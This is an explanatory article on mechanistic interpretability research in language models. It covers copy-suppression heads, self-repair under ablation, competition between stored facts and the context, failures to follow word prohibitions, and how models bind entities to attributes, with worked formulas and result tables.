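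The 95.2% result doesn't explain how the head arrives at its attention weights, because the QK part keeps the real weights and only discards some tokens. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the predicted tokens' unembedding vectors, they recovered 25% of the effect. Counting related word forms and fitting a separate scale and offset for each token raised this to 61%. The filters are also fairly permissive, since they preserved more than half the effect of many other late heads, although head 10.7 scored highest.

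The ablation recovers 82% of the effect when measured by the net change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the absolute size of the change on each token. One reason is that the head sometimes shifts the logit of a correct but very unlikely token, which affects the loss but barely affects the KL divergence. McDougall and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot say exactly when the head will act in a given context, or how strongly.

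### The same behaviour under other names

Olsson and colleagues had earlier reported anti-induction heads in large models. These heads find the earlier occurrence of a repeated sequence and lower the logit of the token that came next. Copy suppression would produce the same behaviour, because induction heads predict the repeated token and a suppressing head then lowers its logit. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several models for suppression on name completion and on repeated random tokens. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 ranked first in GPT-2 Small on each. Sequences of random tokens have no names or grammar, so the suppression on the name task is unlikely to be specific to names. Head 10.7 also suppresses words in prompts that contradict a stored fact. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) attributes this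 more to general copy suppression than to selection against falsehoods.

There is less evidence from other models. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that the QK test picked out most clearly are among the three that lower the correct name's score the most. Pythia models have weaker copy suppression, and nobody has traced its mechanism there in the same detail.

### What happens when a copier is missing

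If we ablate the three name movers, the logit difference falls by less than their contribution to "Mary", because later heads change what they do. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair.

Copy suppression produces self-repair without any component needing to detect a fault. Once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have little left to suppress. McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing the name movers' input to the negative heads with activations from sentences about unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and the first "John", with attention differing by 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

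To divide the repair among the later heads, the researchers compared each one's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y):

`share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)`

The two negative heads together account for 39%. Backup heads also contribute, by a different mechanism. They are copiers, and the name movers' output turns their attention away from names:

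| Type of head | Attention to "Mary" while name movers predict it | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After ablation of the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | more | lowers its logit | attends less, so suppresses less |
| Backup | less | raises its logit | attends more, so copies more |

It is still unclear what the backup heads respond to. Removing the "Mary" unembedding direction from the name movers' output had little effect on most of them, so they must depend on some other part of that output. Even for head 10.7, the rest of the output mattered slightly more than that direction. Matching a predicted word therefore doesn't fully explain how these heads behave, even on the task where researchers have studied this mechanism most closely.

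### Self-repair beyond the name task

Name completion is a narrow setting, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested general text. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, which is called resample ablation. They then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect (DE) on that logit:

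`self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE`

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many late heads in several model families showed some self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens it overcorrected, and ablation improved the prediction.

Part of the repair involves no head or neuron at all. Before the unembedding, layer normalisation divides the stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution counts for more. If nothing else changes, then:

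`Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE`

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02 (all invented values), the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough.

Some MLP neurons also work much like copy suppression. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7x, then ablating the head removes both effects and the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few such neurons often account for much of the repair in the last MLP, but which ones do so depends on the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

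Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. An ablation compares a component's presence with its absence, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on after damage from one that responds in proportion to the signal all along. They therefore varied the signal by degrees. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons carrying more than half of the verdict. They set these neurons to a strength λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. The contribution of a later component r to the verdict was close to a straight line:

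`E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ`

Of the 81 later components the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which makes them "counterweights" to the original signal. For example, a component with own = 0.4 and γ = −0.4 contributes nothing in the normal model and 0.4 at λ = 0. An ablation would make it look like a dormant backup, even though its response to the signal did not change. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

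This is good evidence against a special emergency mechanism, at least for those components. It does not identify which signal backup heads respond to. The law also holds only between −1 and 1, and the response levels off outside that range. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they audited to normalisation, far below the earlier estimate. But the two estimates used different interventions, and swapping a value for its opposite does not necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm as ablation does.

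Rushing and Nanda's more speculative idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, is that several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. A backup head would then be an ordinary head that is normally inactive because an earlier head has already done its job. The evidence for this is that backup name movers also copy names in general text, and they start doing so on the name task when given the stream that the name movers read. But previous-token and induction heads do not seem to get repaired, so the idea cannot cover every head.

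Self-repair and copy suppression don't require dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, since both occur in Pythia models trained without it. Dropout might still increase self-repair by leading models to develop backup heads. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that fine-tuning on the name task increased self-repair of name mover 9.9, and proposed, but did not test, that dropout had led to more backup heads.

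### Why training might produce suppressing heads

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories, all of which they call speculative. One is that suppression limits overconfidence. Raising the probability of a word from 99% to 99.9% reduces the loss by only 0.009 if the word is right. If it is wrong and the alternatives shrink in proportion, the loss rises by 2.3. Head 10.7 does make the model's predictions less concentrated and less overconfident, while most heads do the reverse, but this could be a side effect of some other function.

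Another theory is that suppression corrects naive copying. Most content words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early heads may learn to copy them indiscriminately and later heads may learn to counteract this. Dahiya and Blondin found that suppression grows after copying in Pythia, which fits the theory, although they don't explain why copying comes first. The theory would also explain why head 10.7 doesn't suppress function words, whose appearance does little to predict whether they will appear again. But function words also have short unembedding vectors in GPT-2 Small, so the model is less likely to be overconfident about them even without suppression.

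GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which inclines it to predict the current token again. The remaining theory is that copy suppression heads may cancel this tendency. This can be only part of the explanation, because Pythia uses separate matrices and still shows some copy suppression.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) is one of two later studies that complicate the idea that suppression corrects mistaken copying. In its small models, the copying and suppressing heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot read the copying head's output or respond to a particular error in it. It makes small adjustments that calibrate that output. These models only sort lists, and the suppressing head in GPT-2 does read earlier predictions, so suppression may have different origins in the two cases.

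Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the logit lens to follow the name task through the layers of six Pythia models. In the four smaller models, the preference for the right name peaked before the output and then fell, while in the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters it was highest at the output. Suppression was also weaker in larger models, falling from about 25% of the logit difference at 410 million parameters to about 5% at 12 billion. They hypothesize that smaller models overshoot and need suppression to correct it. Here the suppressed name is the right one, which fits the overconfidence theory better than the naive-copying theory. Overshoot and suppression also developed broadly together over training, but Gupta and colleagues did not intervene on either, and the size of the overshoot depends on the method used to read the intermediate layers.

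What caused these heads to form may differ from what makes them useful in the finished model. For example, they could have started suppressing related word forms later.

### Judging a head by ablation

Head 10.7 looks like a defect when judged only on the name task, but ablating it makes the model's predictions on web text worse. An ablation score therefore depends on both the head and the texts used to measure it.

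Self-repair causes a different error, in which an important head appears unimportant. Gupta and colleagues ablated enough of the heads that retrieve names to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution in each Pythia model. They then repeated the ablation while holding selected backup heads, or both these and the copy-suppression heads, at their normal outputs:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
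|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the 410M model, the ablation slightly improved the logit difference, so a researcher relying on that result would conclude that these heads do nothing. Freezing the heads that respond to the ablation reveals nearly all of the missing contribution. Compensation hides much less of the damage in the larger model, so comparing ablation scores between sizes partly compares how well the models compensate. These figures come from templated name sentences, and results on other tasks may differ.

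Ordinary ablation also tends to miss the backup heads, since they contribute little while the main heads are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by how much more ablating each one matters once the three name movers are gone. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when the ranking used single ablations of the intact model.

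The replacement value matters as well. On the λ scale of Ahmad and colleagues, an ablation that sets a neuron to v has this strength:

`λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ`

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two matching statements, and Δ is its value on the opposite statement minus its value on the original. If those values are 1 and 3, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2, which is twice as far from neutral as a full reversal. If they are 1.9 and 2.1, setting it to zero gives λ = −20. Zero ablation can therefore do far more than remove a signal, and the size of the effect varies with the example.

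Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation factor, and they also suggest path patching to limit the disturbance. They are less worried about circuit searches, where a researcher only needs to know whether a component belongs to the circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom changes which ones stand out, but it can cause a borderline head to be wrongly included or excluded.

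## When the context contradicts a stored fact or an instruction forbids a word

Copy-suppressing heads could help when a prompt contradicts a fact stored in the model's weights or forbids a word. In both cases, the word to avoid is already in the context, where other heads can copy it.

### A false statement against a stored fact

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the model can either copy "Google" or recall "Apple". They used 10,000 prompts per model, drawn from a dataset that pairs facts with plausible falsehoods. GPT-2 Small gave the false word a higher probability than the true one 96% of the time.

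Many of the heads involved also appear in the name-completion circuit. Name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are among the heads that contribute most to the copied word, and the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 supply about 70% of the total contribution against it. These two negative heads attend mainly to "Google" rather than to the subject, "iPhone". They favour the fact by lowering the logit of "Google" by about 1.1 each, without promoting "Apple". Ablating both cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

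Ortu and colleagues then strengthened the two heads by multiplying one attention weight in each, the weight from the last position i to the false word at position j:

`A(i, j) → α · A(i, j)`

They did this after the softmax, so the other weights stayed the same and the total could exceed 1. With α = 5, the model ranked the true word above the false one in 50% of cases. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three such weights raised the share from 30% to 50%. The heads only lower the false word's score, so the true word comes out ahead only if other components already support it. Ortu and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect as strengthening factual recall.

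### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

These heads might suppress only words that conflict with the model's stored facts, or they might suppress any copied word. Both explanations predict the same result when the prompt's statement is false. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* distinguished between them by putting the true word in the prompt: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". A head that suppresses only conflicting words would have nothing to suppress here, so strengthening it should do little harm.

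The share of correct answers fell steadily as α rose. In GPT-2 Small it dropped below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10. In Pythia-6.9B it also fell below 70% at α = 10, and most of the incorrect answers were "the" or "also". An α of 10 pushes a head far outside its normal range, so the size of the change may have caused some of the drop. But the decline began at smaller values, as we would expect from general copy suppression.

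The same study found that the true answer was part of the subject in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, as in a prompt about who makes Microsoft Office 2007. At α = 10, GPT-2 Small gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest, where 45% of its answers were neither the true nor the false word. The intervention suppresses copying only from the false word's position, so the model can still copy the answer from the subject. Much of what looked like recall in GPT-2 Small may be copying from the subject. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening the heads still raised the share of factual answers from about 30% to 40% when the subject contained no hint of the answer.

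Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another fault in the data. The prompts were supposed to include only facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 Small did so for just 5,179 of its 10,000. The main result survived stricter filtering. It was less stable across prompt formats and models, as these shares of factual answers show:

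| Model and prompts | Normal | Heads strengthened (α = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, original prompts | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-2 Small, refiltered prompts | 5% | 45% |
| GPT-2 Small, ending in a question | 50% | 64% |
| Pythia-6.9B, original prompts | 30% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refiltered prompts | 15% | 22% |

The question version ends with "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", so it doesn't repeat the false sentence's wording. That change alone had about as much effect as strengthening the heads, although the question prompts passed an extra filter and don't exactly match the others. Strengthening the heads on these questions left only 175 of the 4,329 answers with the false word, but over 1,300 answers were neither the false word nor the correct one. This again fits the idea that the heads suppress copying without supplying the fact.

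In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured the copied word but no concentrated group of heads that favoured the fact. The model may spread that role over more heads, or the logit lens may miss the important ones.

The effect of a head also depends on the topic. In GPT-2 Small, strengthening the two heads made the fact the more common answer only for prompts about vehicles, computers and telecoms, and the names of vehicles and computers usually begin with the maker's name. In Pythia-6.9B, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* found that head 24.5 favours the copied word when the answer is a place and the fact when it is a language. Li and colleagues (2025) found, according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), that heads favouring the context and heads favouring memory can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Calling a head "factual" on the basis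 of one set of prompts is therefore risky.

### Contextual entrainment

Copying can also cause errors when nothing in the prompt is false. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models give a token, even a random one, a higher logit merely because it appeared earlier in the prompt. They call this contextual entrainment and distinguish it from the copying of repeated sequences by induction heads. They also identified heads whose ablation reduces contextual entrainment. Unlike head 10.7, these heads favour words from the context.

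Niu and colleagues considered the heads largely specific to one task or relation, although the sets they found for different relations overlapped. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, examined that overlap with prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The opening sentence is true, but it makes "Tokyo" compete with "Beijing". They measured the margin M, the logit difference between the right answer and the distractor, with and without the opening sentence. They then ablated a set of heads and calculated how much of the lost margin came back:

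`recovery = (M_ablated − M_distracted) / (M_clean − M_distracted)`

For example, if the distractor lowers the margin from 5 to 1 and ablation brings it back to 4, recovery is 0.75.

For each of 19 relations, Zheng and Shi trained an on–off mask over the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B and kept the 80 highest-ranked heads. They ran another search on a mixture of all the relations. The 80 heads from the mixed search included an average of 33 from each single-relation set, compared with about six expected by chance. This is better evidence of overlap than the 75 heads that also appeared in at least one single-relation set, because about 63 would do so by chance over 19 searches.

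The shared heads also account for most of the recovery. Average recovery was 1.46 for the mixed set and 1.40 for sets found on the relation being tested. It was 1.35 for the 80 heads that the single-relation searches returned most often, and 0.08 for rarely returned heads. A set found on one relation still works best on that relation, and somewhat better on related relations than on unrelated ones. Searches in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same general pattern.

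A recovery above 1 means that ablation pushed the model away from the distractor more than the distractor had drawn it in, so zeroing 80 heads does more than undo entrainment. In a gentler test, Zheng and Shi replaced the shared heads' outputs at the answer position with their outputs on the prompt without the distractor, which recovered 60% of the lost margin. Zeroing the shared heads did not hurt accuracy on ordinary relation prompts. But when the task was to use information given in the prompt, it reduced how often the right answer was among the top ten predictions from 67% to 61%. Some of these heads probably also support useful copying.

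### Attention to a forbidden word

An instruction such as "Do not mention white bear" places the forbidden words in the context, where entrainment could make them more likely. Psychologists have reported a similar rebound in people, who may think of a white bear more after being told not to. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found a rebound in language models immediately after such instructions. It grew when longer or semantically related text followed, while repetitive text helped suppression. In their circuit analysis, early layers suppressed the forbidden tokens and a few middle-layer heads amplified them.

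Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared several instructions in Llama 3.1 8B. A request to describe an arctic environment might come with "Include white bear in the description", "Do not mention white bear" or an unrelated prohibition, "Do not mention flowers". Average attention to the words for the concept was slightly lower when the instruction forbade the concept (0.010) than when it asked for it (0.012). Some middle-layer heads attended more to the words when they were forbidden, and head 14.4 showed the largest increase, at 0.068 of its attention.

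That increase could be a response to prohibitions in general, so the unrelated prohibition serves as a control. Overall attention to the concept barely differed between the direct and the unrelated prohibition (0.0104 against 0.0095, p = .55), but seven matched pairs are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Some individual heads did differ, and head 14.4 again had the largest increase, at 0.053 (p = .006). In a model with 1,024 heads, a handful would reach that significance level by chance. Still, three of the five heads with the largest increases were also among the top ten in the comparison with direct mention, so the pattern may be real.

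Head 10.7 attends to the words it suppresses, so extra attention to a forbidden word does not show that a head makes the word more likely. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not measure what these heads write. Descriptions written under the direct prohibition were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept (a similarity of 0.285) than descriptions written with no instruction (0.273). But descriptions written under the unrelated prohibition were closer still (0.297), so naming the concept may not be the cause. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that broke the prohibition, so they could not compare them with outputs that obeyed it.

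### When a prohibition fails

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, made that comparison in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. The test had 2,500 prompts with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, and told the model not to use the expected word. Let P₀ be the probability of that word without the prohibition. Over 40,000 sampled answers, the model used the forbidden word 5% of the time when P₀ was below 0.2 and 44% of the time when it was at least 0.8. Rana fitted this curve, in which σ is the logistic function:

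`probability of a violation ≈ σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀)`

At P₀ = 0.9 this gives 39%, although individual prompts vary widely around the curve.

To look inside the model, Rana classed a prompt as a failure if the model's greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at each step, contained the forbidden word. For prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, the averages under the prohibition were:

| Measure | Obeyed (465 prompts) | Violated (438 prompts) |
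|---|---|---|
| Fall in the forbidden word's probability | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Attention to the forbidden word | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Attention to "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Last attention layer's contribution to the word's logit | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Last MLP's contribution to the word's logit | +9.7 | +12.4 |

Part of the gap in the first row follows from the definition, since a violation requires the forbidden word to remain probable. Attention at the moment of answering does not distinguish failures from successes. Across all prompts, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. These figures average over every head in a layer, so a few heads could still differ between the groups. In the last layer, attention lowers the forbidden word's logit in both groups, but most of the difference between them comes from the MLP (2.8 logits, against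 0.4 for attention).

Rana also patched the residual stream at the answer position from a run without the prohibition into a run with the prohibition, one layer at a time. In prompts where the model had obeyed, patching after layer 25 (counting from 0) raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07, while patching after layer 26 raised it by 0.24. Later layers can still read the prohibition from earlier positions, so these results place much of the suppression in the last two of the model's 28 layers. Patching any single layer's attention output changed the probability by no more than 0.10.

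In prompts where the model had failed, the same patch lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.15, so the prohibition had tended to raise it in that sample, which Rana balanced across levels of P₀. Over the full set, the prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Naming a word can therefore make it more likely, but most failures have another explanation. In 40% of failures, the prohibition lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to keep the model from using the word. Rana suggests leaving the forbidden word out of the instruction but did not test this.

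Heads like 10.7 could help the model follow an instruction that forbids a word, but they cannot be the whole mechanism. "Use the word Paris" and "Do not use the word Paris" both put "Paris" in the context, so a general copy suppressor would treat them the same way unless other components signaled the negation. In Rana's experiments, the direct effect of late attention was also small compared with that of the MLPs. Attention must still matter indirectly, because the MLPs depend on heads to bring the instruction to the answer position. Rana patched whole layers rather than single heads, so it is unknown which heads carry the instruction and whether any of them are copy suppressors.

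## How models tie an attribute to the right entity

In the name task and under a prohibition, a model can find an answer by ruling out a word that the text repeats or an instruction forbids. That strategy fails on a text such as "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Bangkok. Where does Bob live?" because each city appears once and neither is forbidden. The model must link each person to the right city. This is the binding problem, which psychologists have long studied in human perception.

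The model can't get the pairing from its weights, since the text could just as well have put Alice in Bangkok. It has to represent the pairing in its activations, and representing the four words alone isn't enough. For example, the vectors for "Alice", "Paris", "Bob" and "Bangkok" add up to the same total no matter which person is paired with which city.

### The binding-ID hypothesis

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model attaches a label to each pair, which they call a binding ID. Alice and her city both get label 0, and Bob and his city both get label 1. When a question names Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose label matches his. The label doesn't depend on the words that carry it, so the activations at the k-th entity e and the k-th attribute a have two parts each:

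`Z_E = f_E(e) + b_E(k)     Z_A = f_A(a) + b_A(k)`

Z stands for the residual stream at that token in every layer. The vectors f represent the content, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the two halves of label k. Two predictions follow:

- **Factorizability.** The first attribute in any text carries b_A(0). If we replace its activations with those of the first attribute in a different text, the content changes but the label does not, so the first entity should now go with the new attribute.
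- **Position independence.** Retrieval matches labels, so moving the activations to other positions in the text should not change the answers.

Feng and Steinhardt tested both in LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta. Their texts name countries rather than cities. For example, one text puts Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The question asks for the city, so the model must also recall the capital. As an example of a swap, suppose a second text puts Carol in the capital of Japan and Dave in the capital of Greece.

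1. Run the model on the second text and save its activations at "Japan", the first country.
2. Run the model on the first text and put the saved activations in place of those at "France". Freeze the activations at "Bob" and "Thailand", so that the change cannot alter them.
3. Ask where Alice lives.

If the activations at "Japan" recorded that Carol lives there, they would not help the model answer a question about Alice. If they contain only "Japan" and label 0, the model should answer Tokyo. The results fit the second possibility. When the researchers replaced only the first country, the new attribute became the likely answer for the first person, and the second person's answer stayed the same. When they replaced both the first person and the first country, a question about Carol retrieved the new attribute, while a question about Alice gave roughly equal probabilities to all the candidates.

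LLaMA models encode position inside the attention calculation, not in the residual stream, so researchers can test position independence by changing where an activation appears to be without changing the activation itself. Swapping the positions of the two people had almost no effect. Swapping the countries had a small effect, because countries in later positions became more probable whichever person the question named. This is a bias towards later words, not a change in the pairing, and Feng and Steinhardt corrected for it by subtracting each attribute's median log probability before computing accuracy.

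### Swapping only the labels

These tests leave the labels alone. A more direct test changes the label and keeps the content. No single activation reveals where f ends and b begins, but the content averages out over many texts:

`Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0) ≈ average of Z_A at the second attribute − average of Z_A at the first`

Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, and did the same for entities. Adding Δ_A at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap their labels. The table gives the predicted effect on our example and the measured accuracy, where the original pairing counts as correct.

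| Labels swapped | Alice | France | Thailand | Predicted city for Alice | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | Paris | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0 | 1 | 0 | Bangkok | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 1 | 0 | 1 | Bangkok | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | Paris | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Guessing between the two cities would give an accuracy of 0.5, so a value near 0 means the model consistently chose the other person's city. The last row is the most persuasive because the two swaps cancel out. If each swap merely damaged the activations, doing both would damage them more. Random vectors of the same size left accuracy at 0.97 or above.

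The labels also transfer between tasks. With three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels from the capitals task, which reduced accuracy to near chance (0.33), and then added label differences estimated on another task. Labels from sentences about favourite foods restored accuracy to 0.80, and labels from coloured shapes to 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the task's own labels. Labels from texts that list all the people before all the countries restored it to 0.87, so the mechanism does not need each pair to share a clause. In LLaMA-65B, swapping labels also changed the outcome of a longer inference, which went from a person to a country, then to its capital, and then to a favourite colour.

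Label swaps worked better in larger models of the LLaMA and Pythia families, but models do not always use this mechanism. In one multiple-choice format, the model reads "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before a film review and must answer with the right letter. Feng and Steinhardt took activations from a text with the letters reversed and copied them in at the last token of each option word and the space after it. Those tokens are the same in both texts and would also carry the same label under the binding-ID hypothesis, so the answers should not have changed, but they almost completely reversed. The activations must have contained the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. They had to use a 13-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions because LLaMA-30B could not do the task, so the different model may also have contributed to the result.

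### A direction for order

The label differences show that labels exist, but not what distinguishes label 0 from label 1. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, traced the distinction to the order of mention. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven items in lettered boxes (coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M, a map in Box H and so on), followed by the unfinished sentence "Box Z contains the". They then took the activations at the box's letter in that sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, most clearly in layer 8, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text mentioned them.

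To check that the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues moved the activation at "Z" along it in equal steps and recorded what the model put in Box Z:

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item at that place in the list | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The third step fails to reach "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or skip the next. Over 1,000 texts, each item's score tended to peak when the number of steps matched its place in the list.

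Later items in a list are normally also further from the start of the text, so the direction might have encoded token position instead of order. Adding filler words before the list shifts every item without changing the order. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. This control does not show how the model creates the ordering, because Dai and colleagues examined only the query, not the list.

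### Three signals for retrieving the answer

A label for order might be enough for two or three pairs, but people use language models on texts with many more. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that order becomes unreliable in the middle. They argue that models combine three signals. In "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?", these are:

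- a positional signal, which gives the place of the right group in the list (the fourth);
- a lexical signal, which carries the word in the question ("Tim") and retrieves whatever the text binds to it;
- a reflexive signal, which points directly to the answer's own token ("tea").

All three lead to "tea" here, so ordinary accuracy cannot separate them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote a counterfactual prompt for each original: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They saved the residual stream at its last token, from the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, and copied it into the run on the original prompt. The patched signals then lead to different answers:

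| Signal | What the patch contains | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of them | | tea |

The model needs the reflexive signal to answer "Who loves tea?" Attention runs only backwards, so the activations at "Tim" cannot include the later word "tea", and a search for "tea" would not match there. The model copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea" in the list, then from there to "tea" in the question. The last token uses this pointer to find "Tim".

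The model could also output "pie" if the patch already contained the answer to the counterfactual question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ruled this out by making the counterfactual answer "cod", which does not appear in the original text. The model did not output "cod" when they patched the usual layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. The earlier patch therefore held a pointer, which can't retrieve a word missing from the text, and the later patch held the answer itself.

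### Which signal decides

When Google's Gemma 2 2B was given a list of 20 groups, the positional signal controlled the answer almost alone if it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many other answers came from groups near the one it indicated, so the signal was blurred rather than lost. The lexical and reflexive signals each favour a single group, which lets them compensate for the blur. If the answer comes first in its group, mainly the reflexive signal compensates. If it comes last, mainly the lexical signal does, and if it is in between, both do. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed this pattern.

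The positional signal works well throughout a list of three groups, but it becomes less reliable in the middle as the list grows. Longer lists also make longer texts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler to match the length of a list of 20 groups. The results barely changed, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. This might help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of a long prompt.

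To see how well the three signals together predict the model's choices, the researchers fitted a formula for the score of each group i:

`Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]`

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three signals indicate. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on i_P. Each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights of the lexical and reflexive terms also vary with the group. The table compares the formula's predicted probabilities with those of Gemma 2 2B on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical.

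| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Bell curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| One exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
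| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 0.95 for the full formula and 0.44 for exact position, which does worse on average than treating all groups alike. Much of that gap comes from representing position as a single certain choice. A bell curve alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84, so blurred position is a far better theory than exact position, even without the other signals. The 0.95 measures the similarity between average distributions, not the share of individual answers the formula predicts, and it comes from runs where the patch had made the signals disagree. In ordinary prompts the signals agree, and the model usually answers correctly.

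### The route through the question

Blocking attention between chosen positions shows how binding information reaches the end of the prompt. In a question such as "Which box is the medicine in?", Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to "medicine" in layers 11 to 16, and accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. Some of the information passes through the token after "medicine". When they stopped that token from attending to "medicine" as well, accuracy fell to 6%. Blocking only the last token's attention to the token after "medicine" lowered accuracy by one percentage point, so the indirect path matters only when the direct one is blocked.

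The same method shows where two of the signals come from. When the answer came first in its group, the researchers blocked the query word from attending to its earlier copy in the list and to the token after that copy, and accuracy fell to 6%. We would expect this if the query word has to get a reflexive pointer from those positions. For questions that rely more on the lexical signal, they blocked the query word from attending to any entity in the list, in any layer, and accuracy was still 90%, so the lexical signal depends only on the query word itself.

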